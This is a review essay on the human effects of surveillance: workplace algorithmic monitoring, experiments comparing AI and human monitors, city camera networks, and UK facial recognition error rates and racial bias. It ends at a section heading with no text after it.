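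Algorithmic management can also make work more convenient. McDonald, Laundon and Williams (2024) point out that shift-scheduling software can give people more notice and let them swap shifts. The same software can also produce short shifts and illogical rotas that suit neither workers nor managers. A parent who can swap a shift on a phone gains some control, even if the app also records when they clock in.

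Newer systems often serve several purposes. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2026), a research and grant-making organisation, describes sensors and cameras in lorry cabs that track speed, location and whether the driver is paying attention. A camera that detects a driver nodding off could save lives. But if the company also uses it to question every stop, the driver may skip breaks that would have prevented the drowsiness. A study that records only whether the cab has a camera would not separate these opposite effects.

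### Who is monitored most

Hertel-Fernandez found that monitoring is common at every level of pay and education in the United States. Monitoring varied most by race, employer size and union membership.

| Group | Report some electronic monitoring |
|---|---|
| Black workers | 82% |
| Hispanic workers | 73% |
| White workers | 65% |
| Employers with 1,000 or more workers | 88% |
| Employers with fewer than 10 workers | 43% |
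| Union members | 85% |
| Other workers | 64% |

Black workers were also much more likely than white workers to have a computer set their schedules (52% against 30%). Hertel-Fernandez attributes the racial differences to Black and Hispanic workers more often being in heavily monitored occupations and industries. If the same amount of monitoring raises everyone's stress equally, it still adds more stress to groups that are monitored more.

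The similarity across income groups may be misleading, because a lawyer whose firm logs website visits and a packer whose scanner times every item both count as monitored. Workers in transport and health care support jobs were especially likely to report monitoring and automated management, which can control how and how fast they move. APA's finding that manual workers report more monitoring than office workers also suggests that exposure isn't equal.

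Health and safety uses may help explain the high figure for union members. Unionised workers were more likely than others to say that their employer used the technology for this purpose (65% against 37%). Unions may have bargained for safer uses, or they may be more common in industries such as transport, where safety equipment is standard.

Some workers are also more likely to be harmed by the system's errors. Researchers told GAO that employers may set productivity targets using data from groups with few older, disabled or female workers. Someone who needs more breaks because of a health condition then looks slow, and may skip the breaks to avoid a warning. Software that scores a call-centre agent's tone can mark people down for their accent. These are mostly experts' concerns rather than measured rates, and GAO discusses them as threats to pay and promotion. But workers who expect an unfair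 score also have more reason than their colleagues to be anxious.

### Does monitoring make people work better?

Employers' main argument for monitoring is that it addresses what economists call a principal-agent problem. A contract can't specify every detail of a job, so an employee can do less than they agreed to and the employer may never notice. Monitoring gives the employer the missing information, and employees who know this should work harder. It may also be fairer to those who already work hard. In the 2024 APA survey, 61% of monitored workers said that monitoring helped ensure they were rewarded for work that nobody was around to see.

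A meta-analysis by Carroll (2006), which looked at monitoring as a way of giving feedback, found that more monitoring was associated with better performance. Siegel and colleagues describe an experiment in which airline captains, who knew their employer was tracking their fuel use, burned less when they had a target. Fuel use is well suited to monitoring because the employer wants to reduce it and can measure it accurately.

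The broader evidence is much less favourable. In 2020, Ravid and colleagues found a small gain in how well people did their main tasks, with a correlation of 0.11, but in 2023, with 21 more samples, they found no evidence of better performance. Siegel and colleagues put the correlation between monitoring and performance at −0.01 and found that it didn't differ between quantity and quality of work. In the APA survey, 59% of monitored workers said that monitoring made them more productive, but the studies that measured performance mostly don't support this.

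One reason may be that people concentrate on whatever the system counts. If a call centre tracks the length of calls, agents can improve their figures by getting rid of customers with complicated problems, who then have to ring again. Workers can also take monitoring as a sign of distrust, and some respond by doing less or breaking rules. That would explain the correlation of 0.09 between monitoring and misconduct. If 50 of 500 unmonitored workers padded their timesheets, that correlation would mean about 68 of 500 monitored workers did. Misconduct could also lead to monitoring, because an employer with a theft problem has a good reason to install cameras.

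These results don't rule out a benefit in real firms. The overall average for performance comes mostly from laboratory studies. In the eight workplace samples, the correlation between monitoring and performance was 0.04, with a confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.11. A correlation of 0.11 would be as large as the one for stress, and in a big company even an effect of 0.04 could be worth more than the software costs. The evidence is therefore stronger against the claim that monitoring reliably improves performance than against the claim that it sometimes does.

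An employer may also have aims that the pooled studies did not measure, such as preventing crashes, protecting customers' data or finding an injured worker quickly. Those aims require much less monitoring than timing every pause. To find people after an accident, a firm needs to know where they are during the emergency, but it doesn't need a year of records of how fast they walked. The 2020 analysis by Ravid and colleagues suggests that employers would lose little by limiting monitoring, since more invasive monitoring correlated with worse performance (r = −0.22), though this result rests on only six samples.

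## Does it matter whether the watcher is a machine or a person?

The workplace studies compared monitored workers with unmonitored ones, so they can't show whether people would mind a human supervisor less than software. In experiments that vary the watcher, people tend to feel less free when a machine rates them than when a person does, but many would rather have a machine than a person go through their data. Automation may matter more because of what it makes possible, such as checking everything a worker does.

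Being watched by a machine could be either less or more harmful than being watched by a person. In the laboratory, people's cortisol rose when they were judged, but not when they were merely in company. A machine can't think less of anyone, so it may cause less embarrassment than a person. But a supervisor takes breaks and can listen to an explanation, whereas *When resilience backfires* points out that algorithmic management applies fixed measures that workers can't negotiate. People may also worry that software will misread them. *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) quotes a student who said "I try to become like a mannequin during tests now" because she feared that exam software would misinterpret her movements.

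### Machine and human monitors compared

Schlund and Zitek ran four experiments. In the first, 107 US adults wrote about a time when AI had monitored and evaluated them and a time when a person had. They then rated how free they had felt and how much they had wanted to resist, for instance by complaining or gaming the system.

The next two experiments took place on Zoom. Small groups spent three minutes thinking up themes for a theme park while either a research assistant or an account called "AI Technology Feed" monitored them. Every group then received the same message saying it wasn't coming up with enough ideas. Afterwards, each person had five minutes to work alone on a list of attractions.

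| Experiment | Measure | Machine | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memories (107 people) | Sense of autonomy, out of 7 | 2.81 | 3.32 |
| | Wish to resist, out of 7 | 3.54 | 2.93 |
| First Zoom task (157 people) | Criticised the monitoring | 30.9% | 6.6% |
| | Ideas per person | 6.07 | 8.37 |
| Second Zoom task (117 people) | Sense of autonomy, out of 7 | 3.91 | 4.61 |
| | Criticised the monitoring | 11.7% | 0% |
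| | Ideas per person | 6.18 | 7.74 |

In the first Zoom task, the assistant left the room and came back to deliver the message aloud, while the AI account stayed and sent text. The second task removed these differences. Far fewer people then complained about the machine (seven out of 60), but participants monitored by the machine still felt less free and produced fewer ideas than those with a human monitor.

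In the second task, people who felt less free did not produce fewer ideas. Something else must therefore explain why people monitored by a machine produced fewer ideas than those monitored by a person, not the deliberate holding back that Schlund and Zitek had expected as a form of resistance. Nobody worked unmonitored, so human monitoring may have increased output rather than machine monitoring reducing it.

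*Performance consequences of automated workplace control* (Dorner and Fellner-Röhling, 2025) found some support for this. In the experiment, 244 people, nearly all students, dragged sliders to the middle of a line. In some rounds, workers earned nothing unless they reached a minimum. Either an algorithm or another participant, who profited from their work, decided whether to impose it. Workers did more when a person imposed the minimum than when there was none, but a minimum imposed by the algorithm made no such difference. After a person imposed the minimum, workers were also less likely to trust that person with any money in a later game. However, the experiment tested the effect of who sets a rule, not who watches.

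### Presenting the monitoring as help

In their fourth experiment, Schlund and Zitek asked 814 people to imagine selling products by phone. An algorithm or a person would analyse some of their calls, either to evaluate their performance or to give them feedback to help them develop.

| Average rating, out of 7 | Machine | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Sense of autonomy, when evaluated | 2.49 | 2.85 |
| Sense of autonomy, when helped | 3.18 | 3.03 |
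| Intention to quit, when evaluated | 5.20 | 4.92 |
| Intention to quit, when helped | 4.34 | 4.55 |

When the purpose was evaluation, people expected to feel less free if the watcher was a machine rather than a person. They were also slightly more inclined to quit, though chance could explain that difference. When the purpose was help, they expected to feel slightly freer with the machine and were slightly less inclined to quit, but neither difference was statistically significant.

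The purpose of the monitoring mattered more than whether a machine or a person did it. Among people monitored by the machine, those offered help rated their autonomy 0.69 points higher than those being evaluated. Among people being evaluated, autonomy ratings differed by 0.36 points between those monitored by the machine and those monitored by a person. This fits Hertel-Fernandez's finding that American workers reported more unsafe work where employers used monitoring for discipline.

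But an employer can't get this benefit just by changing the wording. Schlund and Zitek warn of a backlash if a firm promises help and then uses the data to evaluate people. *The algorithmic management paradox*, a review of research on digital workplaces, concludes that presenting monitoring as help can work when the feedback is separate from automatic discipline.

Even when monitoring is meant to help, people sometimes care whether a person or a machine is doing it. Nikolova (2026), in *Let Me Check on You*, asked 2,172 Dutch adults to rate a factory worker's job before and after the employer introduced a safety system. The system looked for faulty machines, missing protective equipment and signs of fatigue. Some respondents read that human supervisors would run it, others that AI would, and others that the two would work together.

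Compared with human supervision, AI supervision lowered respondents' expectations of the worker's job satisfaction by 0.15 standard deviations. It lowered their ratings of respect for the worker's dignity and privacy by about 0.4, even though they thought it would be roughly as effective. Combining AI with human supervisors gave almost the same results as AI alone. One possible reason is that a system that detects a missing helmet can also be used to punish the person not wearing it. But respondents were rating someone else's hypothetical job, and only about half of them were working.

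### When people prefer a machine

*Humans judge, algorithms nudge* (Raveendhran and Fast, 2021) found the opposite preference in five experiments with 3,499 people. In the first, 117 students chose whether an algorithm or a human analyst would run an app that would track them during a test and send them feedback. Most (79%) chose the algorithm.

In another experiment, 215 business students considered two jobs that required a badge recording their social interactions. They were more willing to take the job where an algorithm would analyse the data (3.54 out of 7, versus 2.66 for a human analyst). They expected to feel freer there and to worry less about what others thought of them.

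Raveendhran and Fast also varied the purpose of the badge among 1,101 employed adults. People preferred the algorithm whether the data would only give them feedback or the company would use it for personnel decisions. In Schlund and Zitek's call-centre experiment, by contrast, people facing evaluation felt freer with a human.

The kind of data may explain part of the conflict. The app and the badge recorded things that are easy to count, such as time spent on a question. Judging a sales call or a brainstorming session requires more context, which people often think software can't understand. Van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden (2025) surveyed 435 European online workers in three waves. In *Algorithmic surveillance and workers’ compliance*, they argue that judging behaviour out of context is a key reason why workers comply with algorithmic surveillance or resist it.

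Another difference is that Raveendhran and Fast's devices recorded the same data in both conditions, so choosing the human meant letting an extra person see it, whereas in the Zoom tasks the person replaced the machine. People may dislike both losing a human supervisor and having a human read what a machine has recorded. Neither explanation accounts for every result, since Nikolova's respondents rated AI worse even for spotting a missing helmet.

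Monitoring by an algorithm was slightly more popular than monitoring by a person, but no monitoring was much more popular than either. In Raveendhran and Fast's fourth experiment, 82% of people liked the situation at an imaginary company without monitoring. That fell to 47% when an algorithm did the monitoring, and to 40% or 41% when a human analyst did, depending on whether the analyst was a stranger or a co-worker.

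People can also be relaxed about a machine that doesn't rate them. In *Observe, Ask, Intervene* (2025), an AI co-host joined online meetings, announced that it would observe the conversation, and later sent people questions. Participants reported no bad feelings about its presence, and one recalled that "it was just kind of there".

The reassurance of being watched by a machine may depend on whether a human sees the results. *For You, Not for Everyone* (2026) cites a field experiment with a virtual robot teacher in which confidentiality made people worry less about the human teacher judging them. At work, a manager can often open the records, so having a machine collect them offers little protection from human judgement.

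Less embarrassment can also make cheating easier. In *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors*, people privately saw a random number and reported it, earning more for higher numbers but risking a fine if an auditor caught them lying. When the rules for checking reports were clear, people cheated about as much with a machine auditor as with a human one. When the rules were vague, they cheated more with the machine. Fewer people exaggerated a little, and more either told the truth or claimed the maximum. An employer that keeps its automated checks secret may therefore encourage the worst cheating.

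### What automation changes apart from feelings

A supervisor with 30 workers can watch each one for about 16 minutes of an eight-hour shift, while software can monitor every worker for the whole shift. The second Zoom task kept the length of monitoring equal, so it isolates people's reaction to a machine but doesn't measure the effect of being watched for longer.

AI can make checking work so cheap that an employer has little reason to check only a sample. For *When an AI Judges Your Work* (2026), Almog, Lippman and Martin paid 208 online workers to write captions for 20 pictures each. Three graduate students spent an average of 54 hours each grading the captions, at a total cost of $6,480. ChatGPT graded them for $11.67, plus a day of a researcher's time to write the program.

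The workers also behaved differently when they knew which grader they had. Those with the AI grader wrote longer captions (251 characters on average, compared with 229) in less time. People and AI both rated their captions worse than the other group's captions of the same length. They were also about twice as likely to use outside tools. Almog and colleagues measured output rather than distress, but their results suggest that checking everything with AI can make the work worse.

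Software can also draw conclusions about what people feel. In *AI Sensing and Intervention in Higher Education* (2026), students gave their views on classroom AI that detects attention or emotion and offers help or alerts a teacher. Their most common concern was discomfort at constant observation. Some described thinking about how they looked instead of about the lesson. One feared that a computer would mistake a look of concentration for anger, and another said they would be very anxious if the system alerted a teacher without their consent.

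These comments suggest that people may be harmed by the effort of controlling their faces and by losing the choice of when to ask for help. But they don't show how often either happens or whether it lasts. There seems to be no experiment comparing people under emotion detection with people under an ordinary camera, and even less evidence on how people are affected by software that guesses their intentions.

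Mistakes can also spread further when the watcher is a machine. A manager who is too harsh harms one team, but software that is too harsh harms workers at every site that uses it. The company can, however, correct the software everywhere at once.

In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) show how hard such a problem may be to notice. They had 382 people make a tool in the video game Minecraft in three ten-minute rounds. After each round, a manager rated them as a beginner, intermediate or advanced, which earned them nothing, 20 cents or 50 cents. Human managers gave the top rating 46% of the time, while a rule-following AI manager gave it 1% of the time. Average pay per round was 18 cents under the AI manager, compared with 29 cents under human managers.

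Human managers may have been too generous, since only 31% of workers rated themselves as advanced. But workers under the AI manager earned 40% less and did not, on average, find their ratings less fair. Workers felt unfairly treated when a human manager rated them below what they thought they deserved, and this reaction was weaker with the AI. If the AI's ratings were too low, its workers lost money without feeling wronged, and a questionnaire about stress or fairness would not have detected the loss.

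Workers were less tolerant of a second AI manager that paid only 11 cents. They found it less fair and became less motivated. The evidence that the milder AI did not demotivate people is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The estimated drop in motivation was 0.07 under the milder AI and 0.14 under the harsher one, and the confidence intervals overlap widely.

Finally, someone misjudged may have nobody to appeal to. The experiments provide almost no direct evidence on how much this matters. Workers in the Minecraft study couldn't talk to their managers, whether human or AI. Nikolova found that adding human supervisors did not make AI more acceptable, but the study tested shared supervision, not a right to have a person reconsider a decision. Researchers could test the value of an appeal by using the same software for all workers and letting only some of them appeal to a person.

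### From an hour to several years

Most of these experiments assigned the watcher at random, so they can show that a machine causes a different immediate reaction from a person, but not whether years of AI monitoring make people ill. Many participants only imagined a job, and those who did real tasks could leave without losing their income.

The reaction could also change with time. An AI monitor may be unsettling at first because it is unfamiliar. Schlund and Zitek ran their experiments before ChatGPT came out, and people who now use AI every day may find it less strange, or know more about its mistakes.

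Studies of people in real jobs cover longer periods but rarely compare the two kinds of watcher. *Artificial intelligence-driven work systems and employee burnout*, a systematic review, found that AI used for monitoring or control was associated with more burnout or strain, while AI that did some of people's work for them was generally associated with less. This doesn't show that the same monitoring by a person would cause less burnout.

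The Minecraft study has a similar limit. It lasted about 40 minutes, and the workers couldn't talk to one another. In a real company, they would have had months to find out that colleagues with a human manager earned more for the same work.

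## What do dense camera networks do to city residents?

Most people who walk past a city camera never hear from whoever runs it, unlike warehouse workers, whose scanners rate them all day. The average effect on how residents feel seems small. A large study in China links more spending on cameras with a slightly stronger sense of safety. Nobody seems to have measured residents' health before and after police installed a network. The clearest accounts of harm come from people whom police stopped by mistake, and from places where soldiers or police use cameras to help decide whom to detain.

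### Feeling safer in Chinese cities

Liang and colleagues collected 156,833 government purchasing notices from 2013 to 2017 and narrowed them to 22,572 contracts in which police in 290 Chinese cities bought surveillance equipment. They matched each city's total spending per resident to household surveys from 2016 and 2018, in which about 11,400 city residents rated how safe their community felt on a scale from 1 to 4.

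Locals in cities that had spent more felt safer and were less afraid of burglary and of walking alone at night. Spending had no clear effect on migrants, meaning people who had moved for six months or more. It also made no noticeable difference in cities where people had little trust in the local authorities.

The coefficient of 0.020 on the logarithm of spending implies that 10% more spending adds 0.002 points, about a hundredth of the paper's headline figure of 0.2. Even very large increases would produce only small gains.

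| Increase in spending | Calculation | Rise in perceived safety |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.020 × ln(1.1) | 0.002 points |
| Doubling | 0.020 × ln(2) | 0.014 points |
| Tenfold | 0.020 × ln(10) | 0.046 points |
| 22,000-fold | 0.020 × ln(22,000) | 0.2 points |

The paper defines its spending variable simply as the logarithm of cumulative spending per head, but it interprets the coefficients in two incompatible ways. For overall safety, it multiplies the coefficient by ten to get the effect of a 10% increase in spending. For fear of burglary, it uses the coefficient of −0.058 unchanged as the effect of a 10% increase, although the standard calculation gives about −0.006. No single scale for the spending variable could make both figures right, so an unusual scale would not explain the headline. No correction seems to have appeared, and the University of Oxford's *Surveillance cameras boost locals'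 sense of safety* gives only the direction of the effect.

Even the small effect is less certain than it looks. Everyone in a city is assigned the same camera spending, so the study has about 200 separate exposures, not thousands. Its standard errors don't account for people in the same city giving similar answers. The coefficient is four times its standard error. With about 47 people per city, a correlation of 0.1 among answers from the same city, after all the adjustments, would reduce that ratio to about 1.7, below the usual cut-off of about 2 for statistical significance. Liang and colleagues also tested city averages, which suit the question better, but report those results only in a supplement.

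The contrast between locals and migrants is uncertain too. The migrants' coefficient is 0.005, with a confidence interval from about −0.015 to 0.025, which includes the locals' 0.020. One test of the difference between the groups gave a clear result and another a borderline one. Migrants with trusted neighbours seemed to gain more from cameras, which may be because neighbours can come and help during a burglary that a camera can only record.

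### Can old protests reveal what cameras do?

Comparing cities could hide a benefit of cameras if cities buy them because residents feel unsafe, or exaggerate it if rich, safe cities buy more of them. Liang and colleagues tried to solve this problem with an instrumental variable, which must affect camera spending but influence how safe people feel only through that spending. They used the growth in protests in each city in 2013.

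The method divides the effect of protests on perceived safety by their effect on spending. Suppose a wave of protests raised the logarithm of spending by 0.5 and perceived safety by 0.010 points. The estimated effect of cameras would be 0.010 / 0.5 = 0.020. But if the protests also led to more police patrols, which accounted for 0.006 points of the rise in perceived safety, cameras would account for the remaining 0.004, and their true effect would be 0.004 / 0.5 = 0.008.

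Liang and colleagues argue that protests target political or economic authorities rather than people's homes, and they used protests from well before the surveys. This makes it less likely that residents were still afraid of the protests themselves. But it doesn't rule out lasting changes in policing, or a factory closure that caused both a protest and years of hardship, so the instrument only weakly supports the claim that cameras caused people to feel safer.

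The survey question also leaves out some possible harms. Someone may feel safer from burglars because of a camera and still avoid a religious meeting because the camera faces the door. The spending data cover police purchases up to 2017, including alarms and access controls, so they don't show the effects of current AI cameras. The result is evidence of a possible benefit, but it doesn't show that surveillance left residents unharmed.

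### Distrust and caution in Egypt

*The Algorithmic State's Eye* (2026) studied harm directly, surveying 400 Egyptians and interviewing 25. People knew that surveillance was spreading but were unsure how it worked. Many saw it as a way for the state to increase its control, and they described censoring themselves. Self-censorship was most common among younger people and those who knew more about the surveillance. An Arabic paper apparently based on the same sample, Ashour's *The Algorithmic Eye of the State* (2025), says the research took place in several areas of Cairo and reports that worries about privacy often outweighed the limited security benefits people saw.

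The strongest predictor of changed behaviour was distrust of state institutions, which people linked to secrecy about the systems. This finding helps identify who becomes cautious, but not how much of their caution is due to cameras. Someone who distrusts the police may avoid political talk even on a street without cameras. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes systematic repression of public dissent in Egypt, which could cause both the distrust and the self-censorship.

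A comparison group would be hard to find, but researchers could compare Cairo neighbourhoods that received cameras at different times, asking the same people about their behaviour before and after. If people became cautious first where the cameras went up first, the evidence that cameras caused the change would be much stronger. If caution rose everywhere after a wave of arrests, the arrests would be the more likely cause.

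The Egyptian and Chinese results are compatible, since cameras may reassure people who trust the authorities and worry people who don't. The average effect across the population could then be close to zero even if many people reacted strongly. But both studies are mainly correlational, and survey respondents in either country may have been reluctant to say they distrust officials.

### Xinjiang and Hebron

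Cameras in Xinjiang, in north-west China, are part of a system of mass detention aimed at Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim peoples. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a police app for *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). The app was connected to a central database that combined information from sources including cameras and checkpoints. The system flagged people for investigation for reasons that included using too much electricity and often avoiding the front door. Some of them ended up in detention camps.

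Cameras in Xinjiang can help officials send people to detention camps, so residents who fear the cameras also have reason to fear the camps. The harms of surveillance and detention there therefore can't simply be added together. Accounts from former residents are strong evidence that the whole system causes fear, but they can't show what the same cameras would do in a city where police couldn't detain people without trial.

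Liang and colleagues report relatively low camera purchases in Xinjiang, although it is among the most heavily watched regions in the world. Their spending data may miss much of the build-up there, either because it came after 2017, when the data end, or because their search did not capture the contracts. Either way, a study of ordinary Chinese cities is a poor guide to the experience of Uyghurs.

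The Israeli-controlled part of Hebron, a Palestinian city in the occupied West Bank, has checkpoints, soldiers and settlers. Amnesty International's *Automated Apartheid* (2023) describes Red Wolf, a facial recognition system that scans Palestinians at checkpoints and helps determine whether they can pass. A Palestinian father told the Washington Post in 2021 that he no longer let his children play in front of the house because of the surveillance, and that relatives from less closely watched areas avoided visiting.

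He describes a loss of ordinary social life much like the one reported in Afghan villages under drones. But a family may also keep children indoors because of soldiers or settlers. Checkpoints existed in Hebron long before facial recognition, so researchers could in principle have compared how residents felt before and after each one got the software, but nobody seems to have done so. Even that comparison would have measured the effect of adding software to a checkpoint, not of putting a camera on an ordinary street.

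### How often does live facial recognition get it wrong?

British police publish more about their mistakes than most forces. In the year to September 2025, the Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces and arrested 962 people after using live facial recognition, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The system wrongly flagged ten people, about one in 300,000 scanned. Police spoke to six of them for less than five minutes each and didn't stop the other four. A trial by London's rail police produced one false match in more than 500,000 scans but didn't lead directly to any arrests (*London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, Liang, 2026).

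South West Londoner reports that the share of alerts that are false, another measure of error, fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025. This share is useful to an officer judging how likely an alert is to be wrong, while a passer-by wants to know the chance of being falsely flagged.

Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged in London were Black. The police said the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant, but its significance depends on what share of the people who walked past the cameras were Black. If the share was one in five and everyone faced the same risk of a false alert, the chance of at least eight of the ten being Black would be about 1 in 13,000. If the share was half, the chance would be about 1 in 18. The exact share is hard to establish because the system deletes the facial data of people it doesn't match.

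Where police use the cameras may explain part of the imbalance. Zoë Garbett, a Green Party member of the London Assembly, found that over half of deployments were in areas with a higher share of Black residents than the city average. The watchlist may also contribute, because the software can mistake a passer-by only for someone on it. If the list contains many young Black men, a young Black man walking past is more likely to resemble one of them.

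The risk of a false alert is small for any one person, whatever their race. If one in five of three million passers-by were Black, the false alert rate would be about one in 75,000 for Black people and one in 1.2 million for everyone else, a sixteenfold difference. Even a small risk could matter a lot to someone who passes the cameras every day, or who already expects the police to treat them as a suspect.

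### The threshold and the two Essex tests

Police can reduce false alerts by requiring a closer match. This setting, which passers-by never see, can also affect whether some racial groups get more false alerts than others. The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested the Metropolitan Police system in 2023. It found no statistically significant variation in false alerts by race, age or sex at a threshold of 0.6 or above, according to the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* reports that at 0.58 and 0.56, the system produced significantly more false alerts for Black people than for white or Asian people.

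Essex police paused their facial recognition cameras after a University of Cambridge study found a different imbalance. The software was better at correctly identifying Black people on the watchlist than people from other groups. Wilding and Booth's *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* describes the cameras as more likely to "target" Black people. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) describes the software as more effective at identifying Black men and stresses that neither Cambridge nor NPL found excessive false identifications.

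Both descriptions fit the result, but they concern different kinds of fairness. Suppose 100 Black men and 100 white men are wanted for the same offences and walk past the cameras, and the software finds 60 of the Black men and 50 of the white men. Every alert is correct and no innocent person is stopped, yet police catch more Black men than white men for the same conduct. That difference can still give people good reason to think that the system treats their community unfairly.

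NPL tested the same software and found no statistically significant ethnic differences at thresholds of 55 and 63, according to Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm*, though the test could have missed a real difference. The software identified 89% of the people on the watchlist in NPL's test but just over half in Cambridge's, according to Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. Lighting and other conditions affect the results, so performance in one place may be a poor guide to performance in another.

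Essex Police chose a threshold of 55 and restarted the cameras in April 2026. The software company reports no false matches in 353,000 scans since then. NPL's test found about one false match per 5,700 scans with a watchlist of 18,000 people, a rate that would have produced around 60 false matches over the same number of scans. A shorter watchlist would produce fewer, but with a gap this large, it would be useful to know how the force checks and counts its alerts.

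### Searches after the event

The largest ethnic differences came from software that searches stored images rather than live crowds. Police upload a picture of a suspect, and the software searches for similar faces among more than 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. NPL tested how often the software returned a match when the person pictured was not in the database. The results below, at a relatively low threshold, come from Quinn's *ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Police Facial Recognition Bias*.

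| Person in the picture | False positive rate | False results per 10,000 such searches |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 4 |
| Asian | 4.0% | 400 |
| Black | 5.5% | 550 |

A false result is only a lead, so these figures are not rates of wrongful arrest. But the difference is more than a hundredfold, and the rate for Black women was particularly high (news report in the AI Incident Database). Wilding and Boffey found in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police forces had lobbied to use the biased system because a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects. The UK's data regulator learned of the problem only in late 2025 and said it was disappointed that nobody had told it sooner (Information Commissioner's Office, *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report*, 2025).

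In November 2026, police inspectors found that the facial recognition system in use was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. The Home Office says it has bought a replacement with no statistically significant bias. Some investigators didn't know that a match was only a lead, and some acted without enough further checks, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests of Ethnic* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. A careful officer can stop a software error from becoming an arrest, so the harm depends on police training as well as the error rate.

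### What a false match is like

Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker in London, volunteers with a group that supports young people in areas affected by violence. In February 2024 a camera near London Bridge matched his face to a picture of his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers questioned him, asked him to prove his identity and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. He said the experience left him distressed, angry and afraid of another mistake, according to the High Court of Justice's *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026).

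South West Londoner reports that officers held him for 30 minutes even though he showed them several identity documents. Much of the harm therefore came from what they did after the alert. If they had accepted his documents and apologised, he might have been late and annoyed but not afraid. The software also contributed, because officers would have had no reason to stop him without the alert.

His fear of another false match resembles anticipatory anxiety. He can't change how much he looks like his brother, and he may not know where the cameras will be next. But this is one man's account, given in a legal challenge, and it doesn't show how long such fear usually lasts. The High Court dismissed the challenge in April 2026, but it ruled on whether the police policy was lawful, not on whether the stop had harmed him.

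Nobody seems to have followed up everyone the cameras wrongly flagged. London has about ten such cases a year, so researchers could interview all of them and check after a month and a year whether they slept badly or avoided certain streets. They should also interview people the system flagged correctly but police did not arrest. Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, told the BBC that most people flagged were not wanted for arrest. Some may be on the watchlist because they are under court conditions, and repeated checks could be stressful even when every match is correct.

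Handheld devices may change who faces facial recognition checks. In November 2026, 100 Metropolitan Police officers were trying them out, according to Big Brother Watch (2026). A fixed camera scans everyone who passes, while an officer with a handheld device chooses whom to scan. This could spare most passers-by, but it gives the officer's judgement, including any prejudice, a larger role.

### Do residents accept the cameras?

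In a January 2025 survey for the Home Office, 64% of people in England and Wales supported police facial recognition to some degree and 11% opposed it, according to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*. Support reached 85% in a London survey that asked about using it to find serious criminals, people wanted by the courts and people who are a risk to themselves, the BBC reports. With this much support, most residents probably don't find the cameras intolerable. But few respondents can have been wrongly stopped, and people may approve of a system even though they accept that it makes them or others uneasy.

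People are also less enthusiastic about cameras closer to home. In a survey of 1,920 US adults about video traffic sensors, those who trusted the government to use the sensors well were more willing to accept them in cities generally, but no more willing to accept them in their own neighbourhood (DCU TrustLAB's *Balancing Privacy and Trust*). Privacy worries reduced acceptance in both settings, but more so in people's own neighbourhoods. National polls may therefore overstate how content people are with cameras near their homes.

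People's attitudes toward surveillance also depend on how a system uses its images. In *AI Eyes on the Road*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked people in China, Europe and the United States about three kinds of traffic surveillance: one with human operators, one that used AI to spot violations, and one that used AI and also displayed offenders' faces and names on public screens. People in all three regions liked the human-operated system best and public shaming least. Chinese respondents were more accepting of both AI systems than Europeans or Americans were. The researchers recruited people online and through personal contacts, so the sample may not represent any of these populations, and they did not measure distress.

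### Measuring distress among people who don't know

Many residents don't know which surveillance technologies their police use. Stults, Brancale and colleagues (2025), in *Community Attitudes Toward the Use of Technology in Law Enforcement*, surveyed 1,915 people in Leon County, Florida, where police use facial recognition and software that reads number plates. For each technology, more than 80% were unsure or wrong about whether police used it. About 60% said they would feel safer with a camera in their neighbourhood, and about a third thought cameras or facial recognition infringed their privacy. Only 13% of the people invited took part, and they were whiter, richer and better educated than the county as a whole. Privacy concerns were stronger among poorer people and ethnic minorities, so concern across the county is probably higher than the survey found.

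When few residents know about the cameras, any distress the cameras cause is hard to detect. Suppose cameras raise distress scores by five points among residents who know about them and have no effect on anyone else. If one resident in five knows, the city's average rises by only one point. A study needs about 25 times as many people to detect a one-point difference as to detect a five-point one. A study that found no effect on the average could easily have missed substantial distress among those who knew.

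Comparing residents who know about the cameras with those who don't would avoid this problem, but the two groups may differ in other ways. Anxious people and people with a history of trouble with the police may be more likely to notice cameras or read about them. Some residents also believe they are under surveillance that doesn't exist. Their distress can be real, but removing the actual cameras would not necessarily relieve it.

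A questionnaire can change what people know. Stults and colleagues briefly described each technology before asking for opinions, which was sensible because many people would not have recognised the names. But if they had then asked about anxiety, some answers would have been reactions to having just learned about the cameras.

Researchers could test how knowing about surveillance affects residents in a city that already has facial recognition. They could measure the mood, sleep and movements of a large group, tell a randomly chosen half exactly where the cameras are and what police do with the images, then compare the two halves over the following months. The information might reassure people in a city with strict limits on surveillance and alarm people in a city without them. The experiment would not capture the loss of privacy among people who never find out about the surveillance.

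## Does surveillance silence people, and does the effect last?

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former US intelligence contractor, revealed how much internet data the National Security Agency (NSA) was collecting. Over the following months people made fewer Google searches on topics they thought might get them into trouble with the government. This is some of the best direct evidence that surveillance deters lawful behaviour, although the drop was modest and nobody has shown that it lasted. Facial recognition seems to weaken protest in China, but fear may not be the reason. The strongest evidence of damage lasting decades comes from East Germany, where surveillance was carried out by people rather than automated systems.

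### Counting what people did not do

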